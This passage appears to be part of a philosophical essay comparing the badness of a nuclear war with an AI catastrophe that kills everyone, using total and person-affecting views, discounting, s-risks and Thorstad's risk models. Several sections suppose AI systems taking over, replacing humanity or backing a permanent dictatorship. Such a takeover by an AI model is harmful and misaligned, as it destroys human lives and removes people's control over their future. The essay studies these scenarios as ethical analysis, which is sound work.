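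Popular agreement wouldn't show that either side was right. The 86% among people who put existential risk first doesn't show that Parfit was right, since that group may have chosen its cause because of this judgement. If numbing is real, intuitions about billions of deaths are poor evidence either way. In an essay on genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic concludes that people can't rely on their feelings at this scale and have to rely on moral argument and law instead.

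Public opinion still matters to a government that wants its policies to reflect what citizens care about, but the data are limited and getting old. Coleman's team collected its answers between 2022 and 2024, before the warnings from Anthropic researchers made extinction a news story. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project that will run nationally representative surveys and experiments on the subject in the United States until 2028.

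## Does the loss of people who would never be born count?

Parfit judged extinction far worse than near-extinction mainly because of the people who would never be born. If their absence counts as a loss, the break-even ratio between outcome A (the war that kills 400 million people) and outcome B (the AI catastrophe that kills everyone) can rise from 21 to many millions, a larger change than any choice of health unit can produce. Philosophers disagree about whether such people count at all, and those who count them disagree about how many there would be.

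### From Schell's "second death" to Bostrom's numbers

In *The Fate of the Earth*, the journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) called the end of humanity a "second death", distinct from the deaths of everyone alive. He imagined two catastrophes to separate them. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people but leaves a few million, who might one day repopulate the Earth. In the second, a substance sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so the species dies out without anyone dying early. A count of early deaths would be zero for the second catastrophe.

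Schell thought that the stakes of extinction were infinite and that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, so people should treat possible extinction as if it were certain. This works as a call to abolish nuclear weapons, but we can't use it to rank extinction risks. If every chance of extinction has infinite weight, a one in a billion chance counts as much as an even chance, so nuclear war, AI and asteroids all rank equally.

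The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) used a large finite number instead. Some people had argued that a war killing several hundred million people and a war killing everyone differed by only one order of magnitude, which is roughly the ratio of 21. Sagan wanted to include the people who would never be born. He assumed a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. With the 4.7 billion people of 1983, the sum is

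$$4.7\text{ billion} \times \frac{10{,}000{,}000}{100} = 470\text{ trillion}$$

which Sagan rounded to 500 trillion. That is a million times the toll of a war that kills 500 million.

Sagan was comparing small nuclear wars with large ones, because he thought a large one might cause extinction through nuclear winter. His arithmetic works for any cause of extinction, but the total depends on his assumption that humanity would otherwise survive for ten million years. Using Grilo's figure of one million years for a typical mammal species would make the total ten times smaller.

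Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives much larger numbers. For his most cautious figure, he assumes that the Earth can support a billion people, fewer than live on it now, for another billion years. His larger figures include settlement of other star systems and minds that run on computers.

| Estimate | Future lives | Break-even ratio between A and B |
|---|---|---|
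| Today's population for a million years | 10¹⁴ | 260,000 |
| Sagan: ten million years | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.25 million |
| Bostrom: Earth only, a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 25 million |
| Bostrom: biological humans in space | 10³² | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| Bostrom: minds on computers | 10⁵² | 2.5 × 10⁴³ |

The table converts Bostrom's figure of 10³⁴ years of life for biological humans in space into lives of 100 years. The last row also assumes that minds on computers would have experiences that matter, and nobody knows whether they would. All these figures are possible totals rather than forecasts, so they measure the loss from extinction only if humanity would otherwise have survived the whole period.

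### The total view

Bostrom assumes that a life usually has significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or whether the person already exists. These assumptions amount to a simple version of the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains. In Greaves's example, which assumes 10¹⁶ future people, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001% is about as bad on this view as wiping out a tenth of the population over the next century.

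The total view is attractive mainly because it treats everyone's wellbeing equally. A child's pain in the year 3000 will hurt as much as a child's pain now, so it seems arbitrary to care less about it. But the view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many philosophers reject the total view because of it.

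Even someone who accepts the total view shouldn't simply take a ratio from the table, because the table assumes that outcome A does no lasting harm. Let $F$ be the number of future lives and $q$ the chance that A costs humanity its whole future. Then

$$\text{break-even ratio} = \frac{8.3\text{ billion} + F}{0.4\text{ billion} + qF}$$

As $F$ grows, this approaches $1/q$. If $q$ is one in a thousand, the ratio is about 1,000 whether the future holds Sagan's 500 trillion people or Bostrom's 10⁵² lives. For futures this large, the ratio depends almost entirely on whether the survivors of a nuclear war recover.

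Going by the 2022 tournament's medians, a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity has roughly a 2% (superforecasters) or 7% (experts) chance of leading to extinction. On the total view, extinction is then at most about 50 or 15 times as bad as such a war, and less if some survivors never rebuild. With Grilo's estimate of one in a million, the ratio would be close to a million on Bostrom's smallest figure. People who share the total view can therefore disagree enormously about how to rank the two risks, purely because they disagree about the facts.

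The ratio also depends on whether the population recovers. If the population stayed 400 million lower forever after A, the war would prevent 4.8% of all future lives, and the ratio would return to 21. That seems unlikely, since populations have usually recovered after disasters.

The ratio would also fall if AI systems with good lives replaced humanity in outcome B. With enough of them, B might not be a loss. People who find that conclusion monstrous have a reason to doubt that only the sum matters.

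### Person-affecting views

Schell asked what crime it would be to cancel people who have not yet been conceived, and who its victims would be. On a person-affecting view, it has no victims, because an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and people who are never born don't miss anything. Outcome B is then terrible only because it kills 8.3 billion people. Its break-even ratio with A is 21 if we count deaths, or about 10 if we count healthy years and include the survivors' losses. These ratios are the same whether humanity would otherwise have lasted another century or another billion years.

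Even so, a 1% chance of B means 83 million expected deaths, so extinction is not a minor concern. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* adds that years of life lost may not be the only harm to people now alive, and that some of them might otherwise have had extremely long and happy lives. If medicine were about to lengthen everyone's life, each death would take away more years in both A and B, so the ratio would stay at 21. The ratio would fall if the war also delayed the medicine, since the survivors would then lose years too.

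Person-affecting views have two well-known difficulties. Parfit described the first, the *non-identity problem*, in *Reasons and Persons*. Who is born depends on which people have children together and exactly when they conceive. A nuclear war would change both so widely that after a few generations nobody alive would have existed without it. Suppose a woman born in 2150 has a hard life because industry never recovered, but still finds it worth living. The war wasn't worse for her, since without it she would never have existed. A strict person-affecting view therefore can't count any of the hardship that later generations suffer because of the war, even if it lasts a thousand years. Yet most people think that hardship is a serious reason not to start a nuclear war.

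The second difficulty is the *asymmetry*. Most people think that a couple has no duty to have a child just because the child would be happy, but has a strong reason not to have a child who would live briefly in constant agony. Ignoring all possible people fails to account for the second judgment. Counting miserable lives as bad and happy ones as zero matches both judgments, but then extinction starts to look like an improvement, because any long future will include some miserable people and the happy lives could not make up for them.

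Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on earlier work arguing that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that people should stop having children. One way to block the step to extinction is to deny that "neutral" means zero. Perhaps a world with an extra happy person is neither better than, worse than nor exactly as good as a world without that person. If so, nobody can add up the misery and treat all the happy lives as blanks, because the two worlds aren't comparable in that way. This saves the asymmetry from recommending extinction, but it leaves no figure for the future people missing in B, so it can't yield a break-even ratio. (A future with more suffering than happiness is a different problem.)

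### Reasons that don't involve adding up lives

Over long periods, counting only deaths favours extinction, because extinction prevents all later deaths. Mogensen notes that billions of people will die if humanity does *not* go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. In Sagan's ten-million-year future, there would be 500 trillion deaths. Hardly anyone thinks this is a point in favour of extinction, so people must mind something besides the number of deaths. One explanation is that they also count the good lives extinction would prevent, but there are other explanations.

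Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, argues that people already have strong reasons to want humanity to continue, apart from any duty to do good. He gives four kinds:

- **Interest.** Much of what people do is worth more to them if others come after them. A scientist hopes that somebody will use her results, and few philosophers would be happy to write only for a private diary.
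- **Love.** Many people love humanity, and would be distressed to see it destroyed in the way they would be if they lost a person they loved.
- **Valuation.** People value singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes, and want such things to go on existing.
- **Reciprocity.** Future people depend on the present generation to exist at all, and the present generation depends on them for part of the value of its own life.

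In an earlier book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler imagined people learning that humanity would end soon after their own natural deaths. He expected them to lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, even though their own lives would be no shorter.

Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's 2018 book, doubts that this is much of an alternative to the utilitarian account. She argues that appeals to love and valuation describe what people care about without showing that they ought to care about it, so the question "why worry about future generations?" becomes "why love humanity?" If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on them while the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that they are self-interested, but she argues that his reasons then seem to assume that future people already matter, which is what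 the standard account claims.

Greaves is probably right that Scheffler hasn't shown why anyone *should* care. But unlike the total view, Scheffler's account explains how someone who sees nothing good about creating extra happy people can consistently dread extinction.

The philosopher Johann Frick reached a similar position in 2017 by arguing that humanity is valuable in itself. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive, but needn't think that twice as many tigers would be twice as good. Similarly, people can have a reason to keep humanity going without having a reason to make it as large as possible. This fits Parfit's judgement about near-extinction rather well, since humanity would be destroyed only when the last 1% of people were killed.

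Elizabeth Finneron-Burns took a narrower position the same year, using Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. She considered whether extinction might be wrong because it would prevent many people from being born, end civilization and rational life, cause existing people pain or early death, or traumatize them psychologically. She accepts only the last two reasons, because only people who exist at some time can object. On this view, Outcome B would be deeply wrong, while a painless extinction that everyone freely chose by not having children might wrong nobody. Critics of both Frick and Finneron-Burns reply that possible people may have a claim to exist. But if they do, every couple who decide against another child leave a claim unmet, and it is hard to believe that they wrong someone.

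Ord's *The Precipice* gives two further reasons why extinction would be bad. The first is that each generation inherits the work of thousands of earlier ones, and a generation that let everything end would fail them. Here Ord, like Schell, draws on the politician Edmund Burke's description of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. The second is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it and act for moral reasons. This argument would be weaker if there were intelligent life elsewhere, or if the AI systems that replaced humanity could do the same.

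Finneron-Burns's view compares the objections of individuals, and each person who dies in A has as strong an objection as each person who dies in B. If numbers can decide between equal objections, the ratio is 21, and otherwise there isn't one. The other three accounts give no ratio on their own because none of them attaches a number to the loss of humanity. Suppose someone thinks that loss is as bad as $w$ additional deaths. The ratio is then

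$$\frac{8.3\text{ billion} + w}{0.4\text{ billion}}$$

If $w$ is 8.3 billion, so that losing humanity is as bad as losing all the people in it, this comes to about 42. If $w$ is 100 billion, it comes to 271. Scheffler, Frick and Ord don't say which value is right. But $w$ doesn't have to grow with the length of the future, so these reasons can make extinction much worse than the deaths alone would, without making it millions of times worse. Outcome A would also destroy some of what these philosophers value, including cities, libraries and perhaps whole languages.

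### Thorstad's result

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the huge ratios while accepting, for the sake of argument, the total view and its claim that all future lives count equally. He asks how long humanity can expect to last if extinction is as likely as many of the people worried about it believe.

The basic model, which Thorstad takes from Ord, assumes that every century of human life has the same value $v$, that the chance of extinction is $r$ in every century, and that a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries in a row is $(1-r)^i$. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

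$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth four centuries if $r$ is 20% and 999 centuries if $r$ is 0.1%. With a population of 8.3 billion and lifespans of 80 years, about 10.4 billion lives begin each century. This gives the following ratios if A does no lasting harm.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected value of the future | Future lives | Break-even ratio |
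|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 42 billion | 125 |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 508 billion | 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 10.4 trillion | 26,000 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 centuries | 104 trillion | 260,000 |

Using the ratio of 260,000 for a million-year future means assuming an extinction risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Few people who warn about AI believe the risk is that low now.

Next, suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and does nothing about later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through is worth $v$ for this century plus $V$ for all the later ones, which comes to $v/r$. Multiplying the two gives

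$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

The risk $r$ cancels out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving it from 2% to 1% raises the chance by one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth at most $v$.

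A gain of $fv$ can still be large. Cutting a 20% risk by a hundredth of its size, to 19.8%, would be worth about 104 million lives. But on Bostrom's Earth-only figure it would be worth 20 trillion lives, because he doesn't allow for extinction in later centuries.

This matters for the argument between forecasters. If someone raises their estimate of extinction risk from 2% to 20% and expects the risk to stay there, then by their estimate extinction is ten times as likely, but humanity has only about a tenth as much future to lose. The expected loss of future lives therefore stays about the same, and only the expected deaths of people now alive rise tenfold.

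*High risk, low reward* tests several changes to the model, and in each of them a high risk weakens the case for prevention further. If risk falls by a fixed absolute amount $f$, such as one percentage point, the gain is $fv/r$. One point off a 20% risk is worth 0.05 centuries, and one point off a 2% risk is worth 0.5. If the value of successive centuries instead grows as $v$, $2v$, $3v$ and so on, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century when $r$ is 20% and 50 times the present century when $r$ is 0.2%. Even a policy that cut a 20% risk by nine-tenths in every century forever would be worth only 45 centuries.

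Much smaller risks also add up, though they reduce Bostrom's figures by less. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* considers a risk of 0.001% per thousand years. Humanity would then have about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years, but its expected survival time would still be about 100 million years. That would reduce Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives by a factor of ten, while a 20% risk per century reduces them by a factor of about 2.5 million.

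### Will the danger pass?

The natural reply is that the risk won't stay at 20%. Sagan suggested that a civilization goes through a dangerous period after it learns to destroy itself, and is relatively safe if it survives that period. On this *time of perils* hypothesis, surviving the present century could lead to an extremely long future.

If the danger lasts $N$ centuries and the risk then falls to $r_l$, the safe future is worth $V_{\text{safe}} = v(1-r_l)/r_l$, and cutting this century's risk by $f$ is worth

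$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}$$

$V_{\text{safe}}$ is the part that can become very large, but humanity has to survive the rest of the dangerous period to reach it, so the formula includes $(1-r)^{N-1}$. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the risk never fell later, this cut would be worth 0.1 centuries.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
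|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily to stay alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

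Thorstad finds three arguments that the period of danger will be short unconvincing. One is that humanity will become wiser. He grants that institutions may improve, but not by nearly enough to cut the risk from 20% to 0.1%, which is a 200-fold drop. If a country with 5% of the world's people united with all the others, the population its government cares about would grow 20-fold. For India or China, it would grow less than sevenfold.

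The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction fear new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let the others pay.

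The remaining argument is that people will settle other planets. This would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century, out of an overall existential risk of 1 in 6. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably overcome colonists on Mars too.

These are good objections, but Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here. AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under one authority able to manage every other risk. If so, humanity has to get through building advanced AI only once, and the danger from it could be short. The danger of nuclear war, however, continues for as long as countries keep the weapons. The time of perils reply therefore supports prioritizing AI more strongly than it supports prioritizing nuclear war. But a single authority with that much power could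 also be the permanent dictatorship on Greaves's list of existential catastrophes.

Using one fixed value of $r$ is also a problem when nobody knows the right one. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humans surviving for a full billion years. If the probability is just 1%, that possibility alone is worth 100,000 centuries in expectation, compared with four centuries in the model with a constant 20% risk. An estimate close to four centuries requires being nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

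Thorstad has responded that giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100,000 still reduces the value of protecting the far future by a factor of 100,000, and that other objections could reduce it further. The arithmetic is right, but 1 in 100,000 is a remarkably confident estimate about the next few centuries. His result is more persuasive as an account of what people who expect huge benefits from preventing extinction must believe about the world afterwards.

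### Discounting

Economists often give future benefits less weight the later they come. If the weight falls by a constant percentage every year, a steady stream of benefits that goes on forever has a finite total value. At a rate $\delta$, it is worth as much as $1/\delta$ years of the same benefits without discounting. Because about 104 million lives begin each year, discounting has a large effect on the break-even ratio.

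| Discount rate per year | The endless future counts as | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 29 |
| 1% | 100 years | 47 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 280 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 2,600 |

Discounting at 1% therefore gives the same ratio as ignoring everyone born more than 100 years from now. Discounting at 3% gives a result not far from the ratio of 21 under a person-affecting view.

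Whether this is acceptable depends on the reason for discounting. Government rates of several per cent partly reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so an extra pound will do them less good. That is a sensible reason to discount money, but it doesn't make a life less valuable. *Pure time preference* instead gives a benefit less weight just because it comes later. At 1% a year, one death today would count for as much as 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Many philosophers think this can't be justified, since the people who die then will lose just as much.

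Uncertainty is a better reason to discount future benefits, since their expected value is lower if humanity may not be around to enjoy them. *High risk, low reward* points out that a high extinction risk can therefore reduce the weight of the future much as pure time preference does, without raising the same moral objection. A 20% risk per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. Applying that discount in a model that already includes the risk would count the risk twice.

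*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes a related economic argument that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. It combines extinction risk with each person's own chance of dying, and either risk can produce a constant discount rate. A person with a constant 1.25% yearly chance of dying has a life expectancy of 80 years. Adding a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction shortens that to 69 years, so the person has less future to protect. That may describe how individuals behave, but a government that counts future people shouldn't discount their lives because present people will die.

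Uncertainty about extinction risk also lowers the long-run rate, which gives the future more weight. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in his review of climate change for the British government. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks this is at least ten times too high. Humanity could expect to last 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 10,000 years at a rate ten times lower. Someone who finds the two equally credible should average the lengths, not the rates, which gives 5,500 years. This implies a rate of about 0.018% a year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, and a break-even ratio of about 1,400.

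## Can an outcome be worse than extinction?

People usually assume that the future lost to extinction would have been worth having, however heavily they discount it. A count of deaths can't test that assumption, because it stops at 8.3 billion, when everyone is dead, so no outcome can score worse than extinction. A scale of wellbeing has no lower limit, because lives can keep getting worse and there can be more of them.

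Suppose the neutral point for life satisfaction is 2, and a regime holds everyone at 1. If people now alive would otherwise have had 40 more years at 5.5, extinction would deprive each of them of 3.5 points a year and the regime would deprive them of 4.5, making the regime 29% worse for them. With a constant population, each further century under the regime subtracts another 830 billion WELLBYs, whereas extinction subtracts nothing more. But if the neutral point is 0, a life at 1 is slightly better than nothing, and the same regime is better than extinction however long it lasts.

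### Tyranny, s-risks and artificial minds

The permanent totalitarian regime that Greaves describes is the most familiar candidate for an outcome worse than extinction. AI could let its rulers stop depending on soldiers, and control of space might remove the threat from rival countries. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first claimed the solar system's resources might gain a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and could then dominate everyone else without fighting. Still, most people who live under cruel governments want to go on living, so a dictatorship would have to be exceptionally harsh for its subjects to be better off never having existed.

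David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define *s-risks*, short for suffering risks, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) as risks of events that cause "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. To distinguish s-risks from existential risks, they describe a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. This would not be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have fulfilled nearly all of its potential, but the unhappy group would be about a million billion times as large as today's human population.

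DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by cause. *Incidental* s-risks are side effects of large projects, such as an economy that depends on workers who suffer. *Agential* s-risks involve deliberate harm. *Natural* s-risks occur without anyone's involvement, as when wild animals suffer on a planet nobody has visited.

Many of these scenarios involve artificial minds. Althaus and Gloor imagine a superintelligent system that is indifferent to suffering and fills space with worker robots, factories and computers that simulate the history of the Earth. If some of these could suffer, the system would create them in vast numbers for even a slight gain in efficiency. In a conflict, one side might also threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a more compassionate opponent. These possibilities depend on whether computers can suffer, which nobody knows.

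Althaus and Gloor respond to the charge of speculation that only one of many routes to vast suffering has to happen. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance of at least one. But the routes aren't independent, since most of them fail together if computers can't suffer or nobody ever settles space. Tobias Baumann's introduction to s-risks for the Center for Reducing Suffering also argues that their probability isn't negligible. The best evidence is probably factory farming, where people used new technology to produce food cheaply and enormous numbers of animals suffered, although hardly anyone wanted them to.

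The essayist Brian Tomasik, whom Althaus and Gloor credit with essentially coining the term, argues in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) that settling space would probably increase total suffering. He recommends working to make such a future good rather than to make sure it happens.

### Why some people put suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that suffering calls directly for help, and that there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. Supporters add that someone in agony needs relief now, while nobody on an empty planet misses being happy. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and many readers feel that no amount of happiness could make up for the child's misery.

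Someone who counted only suffering would regret the pain and fear of the people who died in an extinction, but not the loss of the future. Most people who give suffering extra weight are less absolute. Let $H$ be the happiness in the expected future, $S$ the suffering, and $k$ the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The future is worth having if

$$H - kS > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{S} > k$$

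If the future holds ten units of happiness for each unit of suffering, someone who weighs them equally should want humanity to survive, while someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight should not. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put the ratio of happiness to suffering at a million to one. They think the ratio is above one, plausibly quite a bit above, but they consider a million far too high for a future nobody understands. They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for every possible future, and would rather make the terrible futures less likely.

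The standard objection comes from R. N. Smart, who pointed out in 1958 that a ruler who wanted only to minimize suffering would have to use a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. The philosopher Simon Knutsson has replied that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem, because their view would require killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. That reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the defect is tolerable. Supporters of either view can also add a rule against killing. Smart's objection is much weaker against someone who merely gives suffering twice the usual weight and expects a mostly happy future.

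Critics also point out that people willingly suffer for things they value, as climbers and new parents do. Defenders answer that these people choose the pain and get the benefit themselves. In Omelas and in most s-risks, some individuals suffer while others are happy, and the sufferers never agreed to the exchange.

None of this makes causing extinction a sensible goal. Althaus and Gloor urge people who share their priorities to cooperate with those who want humanity to survive, because opposing each other would waste both sides' effort. Preventing extinction and preventing astronomical suffering can still conflict. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers the two risks together partly because reducing one may increase the other. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters, which make humanity more likely to survive a war but could lead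 to a worse future if the survivors rebuilt with harsher values.

### What would come after humanity?

Nuclear war and AI could each kill everyone but leave very different worlds behind. After a war, intelligent life might or might not evolve again on Earth. After an AI takeover, AI systems might spread through space and prevent anything else from developing there.

William MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell write in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) that if only humans died out, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50%, there is a 75% chance that somebody takes humanity's place. This is probably too high for a nuclear war, since a nuclear winter severe enough to kill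 every human would kill many other species too.

The table shows how these assumptions change the break-even ratio between outcome A (the nuclear war) and outcome B (the AI catastrophe). The ratios are based on the total view, with a long human future valued at 1. They also assume that A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to extinction, that any new species or aliens would do as well as humans, and that the future is so long that the deaths of people now alive make little difference to the total.

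| What AI systems do after B | Value of their future | Ratio if nobody replaces humans after a nuclear extinction | Ratio if somebody does, 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, with lives as good as human ones | 1 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Spread, with lives half as good | 0.5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Spread, but feel nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Spread, and suffer as much as humans would have flourished | −1 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

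A ratio close to 0 means that B is a smaller loss than A, even though everyone alive dies in B. If the AI systems would feel nothing and the chance of a replacement is 75%, B is four times as bad as extinction by nuclear war. On a person-affecting view, these comparisons don't matter, because the people who die lose the same amount whoever comes after them.

There is little evidence about which row is right. Althaus and Gloor accept that an indifferent system might create happy minds by accident, but they think suffering is more likely because people value only a small share of the things such a system could build. But one reader of an earlier essay by Trammell sees no strong reason to think that pain is easier to produce than pleasure, and expects that minds able to choose would seek out what they enjoy. That argument is stronger for systems with some control over their own lives than for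 workers that someone else designs.

Someone who cares only about suffering might be relieved if nuclear war left the Earth lifeless. The same person could still regard an AI takeover as the worst possible result, because the AI systems themselves might suffer.

### How good would a surviving future be?

MacAskill, who earlier argued that survivors of a collapse would probably rebuild, now thinks the quality of the future may matter as much as whether humanity has one. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) opens a series of essays on this idea. The expected value of the future is roughly

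$$\text{value} = S \times F$$

Here $S$ is the chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe that makes the future almost worthless, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. $F$, for flourishing, is how good the future would be on average if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a share of the best feasible future.

MacAskill uses 80% for $S$ and 10% for $F$. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 100%. Since a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, the gain would be 2% of the best feasible future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

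| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from making every surviving future the best | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |

If the chance of survival were 50%, close to Christiano's estimate for AI development at full speed, and $F$ were still 10%, the ratio would be 9. The ratio is much more sensitive to $F$ than to the chance of survival. MacAskill puts $F$ low because he thinks even a world free of today's obvious problems could fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as any might put $F$ at 90%. With an 80% chance of survival, removing the risk would then be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

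These ratios measure the size of each problem, not how much anyone can do about it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival but also 10 to 100 times as hard to improve, so the two factors roughly cancel out. They regard this difficulty as the weakest point in their case. Anyone can stockpile masks against a pandemic, but rules about the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space need many governments to agree. The work might also take too long to help if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

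In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), one participant argued that more people will help prevent extinction than improve the distant future, so preventing extinction is easier but improving the future is more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing. The US government values a life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the risk that everyone in the country dies by a tenth of a percentage point. They may spend some of that money if they come to believe the risk is real, but few people would ever pay to make good use of distant galaxies.

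Another worry is that improvements made now won't last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how well the future could go, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. His estimate is subjective, but a permanent AI-backed government is one plausible way today's choices could last.

The model assumes that $F$ is positive. If the average surviving future were bad, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. The model also counts both nuclear extinction and AI takeover as failures to survive, so it can't rank one above the other. But many of MacAskill's suggestions for raising $F$ are about AI, including preventing a small group from using it to seize power and giving AI systems good values. Someone persuaded by him might therefore spend more on AI and less on preventing nuclear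 war without thinking that AI is more likely to kill everyone.

### Which worlds get saved?

Preventing a catastrophe may also be evidence about the kind of world that survives. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) considers two theories of human nature. In one, violence keeps declining until it disappears, while in the other, people will always be prone to wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit either world, but a war that threatens extinction is much more likely in the violent one. So people who prevent nuclear wars mostly save violent worlds, whose futures may be worse.

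MacAskill and Trammell later gave this some numbers. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well run | Badly run |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 19% | 1% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe | 2% | 38% |

Before anything happens, the expected value of a surviving future is 10%. Now suppose someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have occurred. The probability that the world is badly run rises to

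$$\frac{0.38}{0.38 + 0.02} = 95\%$$

and the expected value of the future they saved falls to $0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 19\% = 1.9\%$. Saving the world is then worth only about a fifth of what it first seemed.

It isn't obvious that careful work on this idea would favour AI risk over nuclear risk, though one reader guessed it would. A world that almost built a hostile superintelligence might be badly run too. MacAskill and Trammell also describe a possible reason to adjust in the opposite direction for AI. If very efficient algorithms are possible, AI takeover is more likely, but each computer could also support more value in a good future. People who prevent a takeover may therefore be saving an unusually valuable world. MacAskill and Trammell think this effect is weaker, but admit that this is debatable.

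Other readers objected that many nuclear dangers come from accidents, which reveal little about human nature, and that people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances. Trammell accepted that much of the work on nuclear risk also prevents accidents. The argument is a reason to value preventing wars somewhat less, but the fivefold reduction depends on invented numbers. The argument also applies only to the value of the long-term future, and the 400 million people who would die in outcome A are worth saving even if their world is badly run.

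### Can caution favour extinction?

Comparisons by expected harm treat a 1% chance of losing 100 lives as equal to one certain death, but risk-averse people give the worst outcomes more weight. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that even moderate risk aversion can make extinction look better than survival.

The argument uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which replaces each probability with a weight. For an outcome $x$, the weight is

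$$R(\text{chance of } x \text{ or better}) - R(\text{chance of better than } x)$$

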